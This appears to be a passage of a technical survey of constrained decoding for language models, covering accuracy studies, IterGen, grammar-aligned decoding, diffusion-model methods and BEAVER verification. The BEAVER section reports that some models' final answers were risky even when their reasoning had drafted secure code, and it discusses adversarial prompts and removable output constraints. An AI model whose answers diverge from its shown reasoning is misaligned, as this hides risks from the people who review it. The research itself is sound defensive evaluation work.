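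The second benchmark, FOLIO, has 203 problems in which the model translates English statements into formal logic for a theorem prover. SynCode enforced the grammar.

| Model | Reasoning, unconstrained | Constrained | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.72% | 28.08% | 31.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.95% | 37.44% | 42.36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02% | 39.41% | 46.31% |

Here the constrained model could reason, because the grammar allows comments after each formula, and it beat unconstrained reasoning every time. With the constraint, the share of Llama's translations that compiled rose from 57% to 86%. CRANE solved 14 more problems than the constrained run. That gain would be statistically significant only if the two methods disagreed on at most about 40 problems, and Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often they disagreed.

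### Whether the prompt or the mask causes the loss

Two studies from 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a grammar also enforced it. Most of the drop therefore came from the prompt rather than the grammar. The requested formats had room for reasoning, but 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-text ones. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

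Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blamed the mask, which they argue distorts the model's probabilities. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.0% with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON schema, and 47.6% with the schema enforced. The schema included a list of steps before the answer, so a lack of room to reason cannot explain the drop.

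Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Lee and colleagues found that automatic matching missed correct MATH-500 answers inside format markup, and they switched to using a language model as the judge. If Reddy and colleagues' scoring had the same fault, their results would overstate how much the mask lowers accuracy.

One of their own results suggests this. They also tested a two-step method in which the model writes a free draft and then converts it to JSON under the mask. The second step mostly involves copying an answer already in the draft, yet for four models it turned 16% to 27% of correct drafts into wrong final answers. In a similar two-step test, Lee and colleagues' models all scored within three points of their free-text results on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues' estimate therefore seems safer to rely on, though the question is not settled.

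### Separating the reasoning from the answer

The two groups do agree on the remedy. When Lee and colleagues let the model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. This method used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

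Reddy and colleagues' drafts raised their 14-billion-parameter model's score on GSM-Symbolic from 37% under ordinary constraints to 53%. On MATH-500 the drafts still helped when both methods had the same total number of tokens, so extra length does not explain the whole gain. Reddy and colleagues also argue that CRANE has no free text to reason in when the output is a tool call, because the call must follow its format from the first token. A separate draft or scratchpad avoids this problem because the tool never receives it.

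Hammal and colleagues addressed CRANE's other weakness, its reliance on the model to write the opening delimiter. Their simplest method lets the model finish its response, then forces it to add "The answer is:" and a value in the right format. With a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, this method scored 87.7% on GSM8K, against 84.9% without constraints and 16.1% when the model had to give the formatted answer immediately. On multiple-choice questions, skipping the reasoning lowered the same model's scores only slightly or not at all.

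The simple method can fail if the reasoning uses up all the tokens. A second version therefore keeps a constrained answer in progress alongside the free text. At each step, it starts a new answer if the highest-scoring token that could begin one scores close to the model's highest-scoring token overall. Every run of this version finished with a parseable answer.

Serving software can now make the same switch. Lee and colleagues ran their open models on vLLM, a widely used serving program. When thinking was on, they left the thinking unmasked and applied the grammar only to the output that followed. Models such as Qwen 3 mark the end of their own thinking, so the software does not have to rely on a delimiter requested only in the prompt.

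*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) measured how much thinking and the constraint each contribute when a model has to produce a causal graph and then reason from it. For Qwen3.5-27B, removing thinking lowered the score by 14.4 points, and removing the constraint lowered it by 9.5. The constraint raised the share of usable graphs from 74.5% to 97.2%. For a 9-billion-parameter model, the constraint still helped, but thinking hurt performance.

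Newer closed models may need the remedy less. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average, whether the prompt asked for a format or JSON was enforced. But enforcing an XML grammar on GPT-5.4 nano lowered its MATH-500 accuracy by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation.

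## What valid syntax does not guarantee: meaning, likelihood and safety

The placeholder text GPT-5.4 nano wrote in its answer field was valid XML, so the grammar could not rule it out. Output that follows a grammar can also name things that do not exist, take a form the model would almost never produce without the constraint, or cause harm. Singh's group has developed a separate method for each of these problems.

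### Checking meaning during generation: IterGen

A SQL grammar specifies where a table name may go, but not which tables a given database contains. In one test, a model under SynCode had to count templates of a certain type, and it queried `cre_Doc_Template_Mgt`, a table that the database did not have. Ugare and colleagues built IterGen so that a program can catch such a name as soon as the model has written it. With IterGen, the model wrote a correct query using the real table, `templates`.

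IterGen has three operations, which work in units of the grammar:

- `forward` generates text until the model has completed a given number of symbols, such as one column name or one sentence.
- `backward` deletes a given number of symbols from the end of the output.
- `view` returns every piece of the output so far that matches a given symbol.

For SQL, the program is a short loop:

1. Call `forward` to generate text up to the end of the next column or table name.
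2. Get the name with `view` and look it up in the database's schema.
3. If the name is missing, delete it with `backward`, so that the next pass generates a replacement.
4. Stop when the query is finished or the loop has called `forward` 20 times.

To delete a name, IterGen must find where it starts, which token boundaries do not show. It therefore keeps a symbol position map of where each symbol starts and ends, and adds to it as the LR parser works. When the parser applies a rule *S* → *S*₁ *S*₂ … *S*ₙ, it replaces the symbols on the right with *S*, and IterGen records the start of *S*₁ and the end of *S*ₙ as the position of *S*. The parser applies the rule only after the next terminal arrives, so the model often has to generate one extra token, which IterGen then discards.

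Under greedy decoding, the model would write the same wrong name again after each deletion. IterGen prevents this by multiplying a token's probability by (1 − γ)^α, where α is the number of times it has already deleted that token and γ is a penalty setting between 0 and 1 (0.7 in the SQL test). Suppose the first token of a wrong name has a probability of 0.60 and the first token of the right name has 0.25. After one deletion, the wrong token's probability drops to 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the model picks the right one.

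On 400 Spider questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 27.8% using IterGen without the penalty (γ = 0), the same as with SynCode, and 34.3% with every tested value of γ from 0.3 upwards. However, the penalty applies to individual tokens rather than whole names, so it can also penalize a correct name that begins with the same token. Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that it can skew the model's distribution.

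On the full Spider set, the averages over nine models were:

| Method | Queries that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50.28% | 28.90% |
| SynCode | 63.72% | 35.22% |
| IterGen | 75.84% | 41.63% |

The paper reports an 18.5% relative improvement over SynCode, or 6.4 percentage points. Four models account for most of the gain, while the other five improved by between 0.8 and 2.2 points.

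About a quarter of the queries still failed to run. One reason is that the loop allows only 20 calls to `forward` and returns the query unfinished when it reaches that limit. Successful calls count too, so a long query can reach the limit without containing a wrong name. Between 1% and 11% of questions reached it, depending on the model. The check also misses some errors, because it tests whether a column is in the schema but not whether the query uses the table that contains it. Another third of the queries ran but returned the wrong answer, which checking names cannot prevent.

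Ugare and colleagues also tested a simpler method. When a SynCode query failed, they showed the model the database's error message and let it try once more. This scored 33.3% on the 400 questions, one percentage point below IterGen, but used 87 tokens per question compared with IterGen's 49.

The IterGen paper also tests whether the method can stop models from revealing private email addresses. Many models have trained on a public collection of roughly 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Each of 100 prompts listed five people with their addresses and then asked for a sixth person's. Each of the nine models leaked real addresses in response to between 45 and 67 of the prompts without IterGen, and to none with it.

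The leak checker needs a list of the real addresses in advance, and it catches only exact matches. A company could supply such a list for its own customers, but nobody has one for all the web text a model was trained on. In one of the printed examples, the replacement address still contained the person's surname and the employer's real domain. The loop also allows only ten retries per address, after which the published code accepts an address even if it is real. The result of zero leaks on these prompts is therefore not a guarantee.

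### How masking distorts probabilities

IterGen's penalty is designed to change the model's probabilities. An ordinary mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step, but it can still badly distort the relative probabilities of complete outputs.

Suppose a model starts its output with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time, and goes on to write something valid 1% of the time after A and always after B. Both tokens can lead to valid output, so the mask permits both, and the masked model still starts with A 90% of the time. Without the mask, valid outputs starting with A have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those starting with B have 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. B therefore accounts for 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, of the valid output the model would write without the mask. With the mask, the model usually starts with A and then has to write a continuation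 that would otherwise be very unlikely.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, defined the distribution that a constrained model should sample from. It keeps the model's own probabilities *P* for the valid strings and rescales them to add up to one:

*Q*(*w*) = *P*(*w*) / Σ *P*(*w*′), for *w* in *L*(*G*), where the sum runs over every *w*′ in *L*(*G*)

To sample from *Q* one token at a time, a program would have to weight each token *t* by what might follow it:

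*Q*(*t* | text so far) ∝ *P*(*t* | text so far) × *c*(text so far, then *t*)

Here *c* is the probability that the model, generating without constraints from that point, would finish with a valid string. It is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. A mask effectively replaces every *c* above zero with 1. Computing *c* exactly is not feasible because it would require summing over all possible continuations.

Park and colleagues showed the effect with Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs ended in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only `00000` and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be `00000`.

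Their remedy is to draw many samples and lower the estimate of *c* wherever the model runs into forbidden tokens. The estimates provably converge to the right values, but on some problems they had barely improved after 2,000 samples. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one programming problem, the method produced 1,588 correct samples, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where the method converged slowly, it produced 69, compared with 363 for masking.

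Özgü, Wu and colleagues (*The Parser Already Knows*, 2026) later estimated *c* with less computation by using information that SynCode already computes. They replayed 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar through the parser and trained a small model to predict which would turn out valid. The model uses the parser's state, the partly written terminal and the candidate token. Adjusting the probabilities with these predictions reduced the distance from *Q*, measured by KL divergence, to between a fifth and a quarter of what it was under SynCode's mask. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with the mask alone.

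Other remedies change the search or the model. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a method that, unlike IterGen, adapts its backtracking to how much probability the constraint has removed. The paper proves that the method's output follows the model's distribution. In *GrammarRL* (2026), further training for a particular grammar raised scores under greedy constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks.

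### DINGO and diffusion language models

*DINGO* (Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) addressed likelihood in diffusion language models. These models start with a block of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order and often several at once. This can be faster than writing one token at a time, but a SynCode-style mask needs complete text to the left of each new token.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts a separate probability distribution for every position in the block. The probability of a whole block is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes it possible to find the most probable valid block exactly.

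Take a block of two tokens for which the only valid strings are `aa` and `bb`:

| Position | Probability of `a` | Probability of `b` |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A greedy method working from left to right picks `a` and then has to pick `a` again, for a total probability of 0.06. `bb` is the better choice, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

With a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens and *d* positions, there are |*V*|^*d* possible blocks, far too many to check one by one. DINGO uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions to smaller problems. It turns a regular expression into a DFA and works out in advance which state each token leads to. It then goes through the block from left to right, keeping only the most probable way to reach each state:

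*W*(*i*, *q*) = max over *q*′ and *t* of *W*(*i* − 1, *q*′) × *vᵢ*(*t*)

Here *W*(*i*, *q*) is the highest probability of reaching state *q* after *i* tokens, and *vᵢ*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* at position *i*. The maximum is over every pair (*q*′, *t*) for which *t* leads from *q*′ to *q*. At the end of the block, DINGO picks the live state with the highest value and traces the path back to recover the tokens. A position that stays blank for now can lead to any state that a single token could reach.

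On the JSON test, output from all four models matched the schema 100% of the time with DINGO. Output from the base version of Dream-7B matched it 15% of the time without constraints and 23% with a greedy mask. The paper's reported gain of up to 68 points matches the gap between DINGO and a third baseline, which took the better of those two outputs for each problem and scored 32%. The test did not check whether the values in the JSON were correct.

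On GSM-Symbolic, all of DINGO's outputs parsed, compared with 41% to 98% for the greedy mask. DINGO's share of correct formulas was only 1 to 5 points higher, reaching 36% for the best model.

DINGO handles only regular expressions, which are enough for a JSON object with fixed fields but not for brackets nested to any depth. If the model writes its answer in several blocks, each block is the most probable valid one given the text before it, but the whole answer may not be the most probable valid answer. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that DINGO only partly removes the distortion, because it returns a single best block at each step instead of sampling in proportion to *Q*.

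Mündler and colleagues were the first to enforce full context-free grammars on diffusion models, but their method can accept a token that leaves too few blanks for any valid completion. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LAVE, a system with a more reliable check. When the model proposes a token, LAVE fills the blanks to the token's left in ten ways, sampled from the model's predictions. It accepts the token if a parser finds that at least one of the resulting texts could be completed.

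Across four models, 99.0% to 99.7% of first attempts at JSON and 90.9% to 97.0% of first attempts at C++ were valid. For Dream-7B, the share of C++ programs that passed their tests rose from 25.6% to 33.5%. LAVE sometimes rejects a good token because its ten samples may not include a filling that works. In a trial on partial programs that could be completed, the samples included a working filling about 98% of the time.

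### Verifying a model before release: BEAVER

All these methods protect only the output that passes through them, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) make this point about their group's own earlier work. The version of November 2026 describes three ways to seek a safety guarantee. Developers can build safety into a model through its design or training, operators can filter or constrain its output after deployment, or someone can verify the model before release. The paper classes SynCode, IterGen and CRANE as constraints after deployment, which do not work if an attacker can remove them. It also argues that building safety in can significantly weaken the model. For both reasons, the researchers chose verification.

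This choice brings the group back to Singh's earlier research on verifying ordinary neural networks. A verifier takes a set of inputs and tries to prove that the network's output meets a condition for all of them. This method assumes that an input always produces the same output, but a language model may respond to one prompt in many ways. Singh has also co-written papers that use sampling to certify language models for bias, for risks in long conversations and for how agents choose tools. Those certificates hold with a stated level of statistical confidence, while BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt have no sampling error.

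BEAVER computes bounds on the probability that a model's response passes a checker, which can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same response. Suppose a user asks for a shell command, the checker rejects commands that delete files, and the possible responses fall into three branches:

| Branch | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` | 0.5 | Complete, passes |
| `rm notes.txt` | 0.2 | Complete, fails |
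| Anything starting with `find` | 0.3 | Not yet explored |

The lower bound is the probability of the responses known to pass, 0.5. The upper bound adds the probability of everything unexplored, which gives 0.8. If BEAVER then finds that `find . -delete` accounts for 0.25 of the unexplored 0.3, the upper bound falls to 0.55. The true probability lies between the bounds at every stage, so a user can stop at any time.

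BEAVER always expands the most probable unfinished branch. Wadhwa and colleagues use the fact that a branch can only become less probable as it gets longer to prove that no verifier of this type can resolve every sequence above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

A prompt counts as risky if the chance of a passing response is below 90%. In the example, the upper bound of 0.8 is already enough to certify the prompt as risky. A prompt certified as safe may still produce a failing response up to one time in ten.

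The BEAVER experiments used five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts for each of three tasks, with added instructions designed to provoke harmful output. The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that samples complete responses and adds up their probabilities. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as the sampling verifier did. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 281 of the 300 and the sampling verifier certified 52. On insecure code, BEAVER certified only 1.2 times as many, and it left 40% to 54% of the prompts undecided, depending on the model. On leaks of Enron addresses, the two gave similar results, though sampling needed 13 times as many runs of the model.

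BEAVER also tested whether a reasoning model's answer follows from its reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues took reasoning in which the model had drafted code that passed the security checker, then computed bounds for the final answer. The answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

BEAVER's results depend on the checker. For toxicity, the checker was a classifier called Detoxify, so the bounds include any errors it makes. For privacy, it was a list of 3,294 known addresses, so BEAVER needs the same kind of advance knowledge as IterGen. The bounds also apply only to the model's unmodified probabilities and to responses of at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. Longer responses have many more branches, which take more computation to explore.
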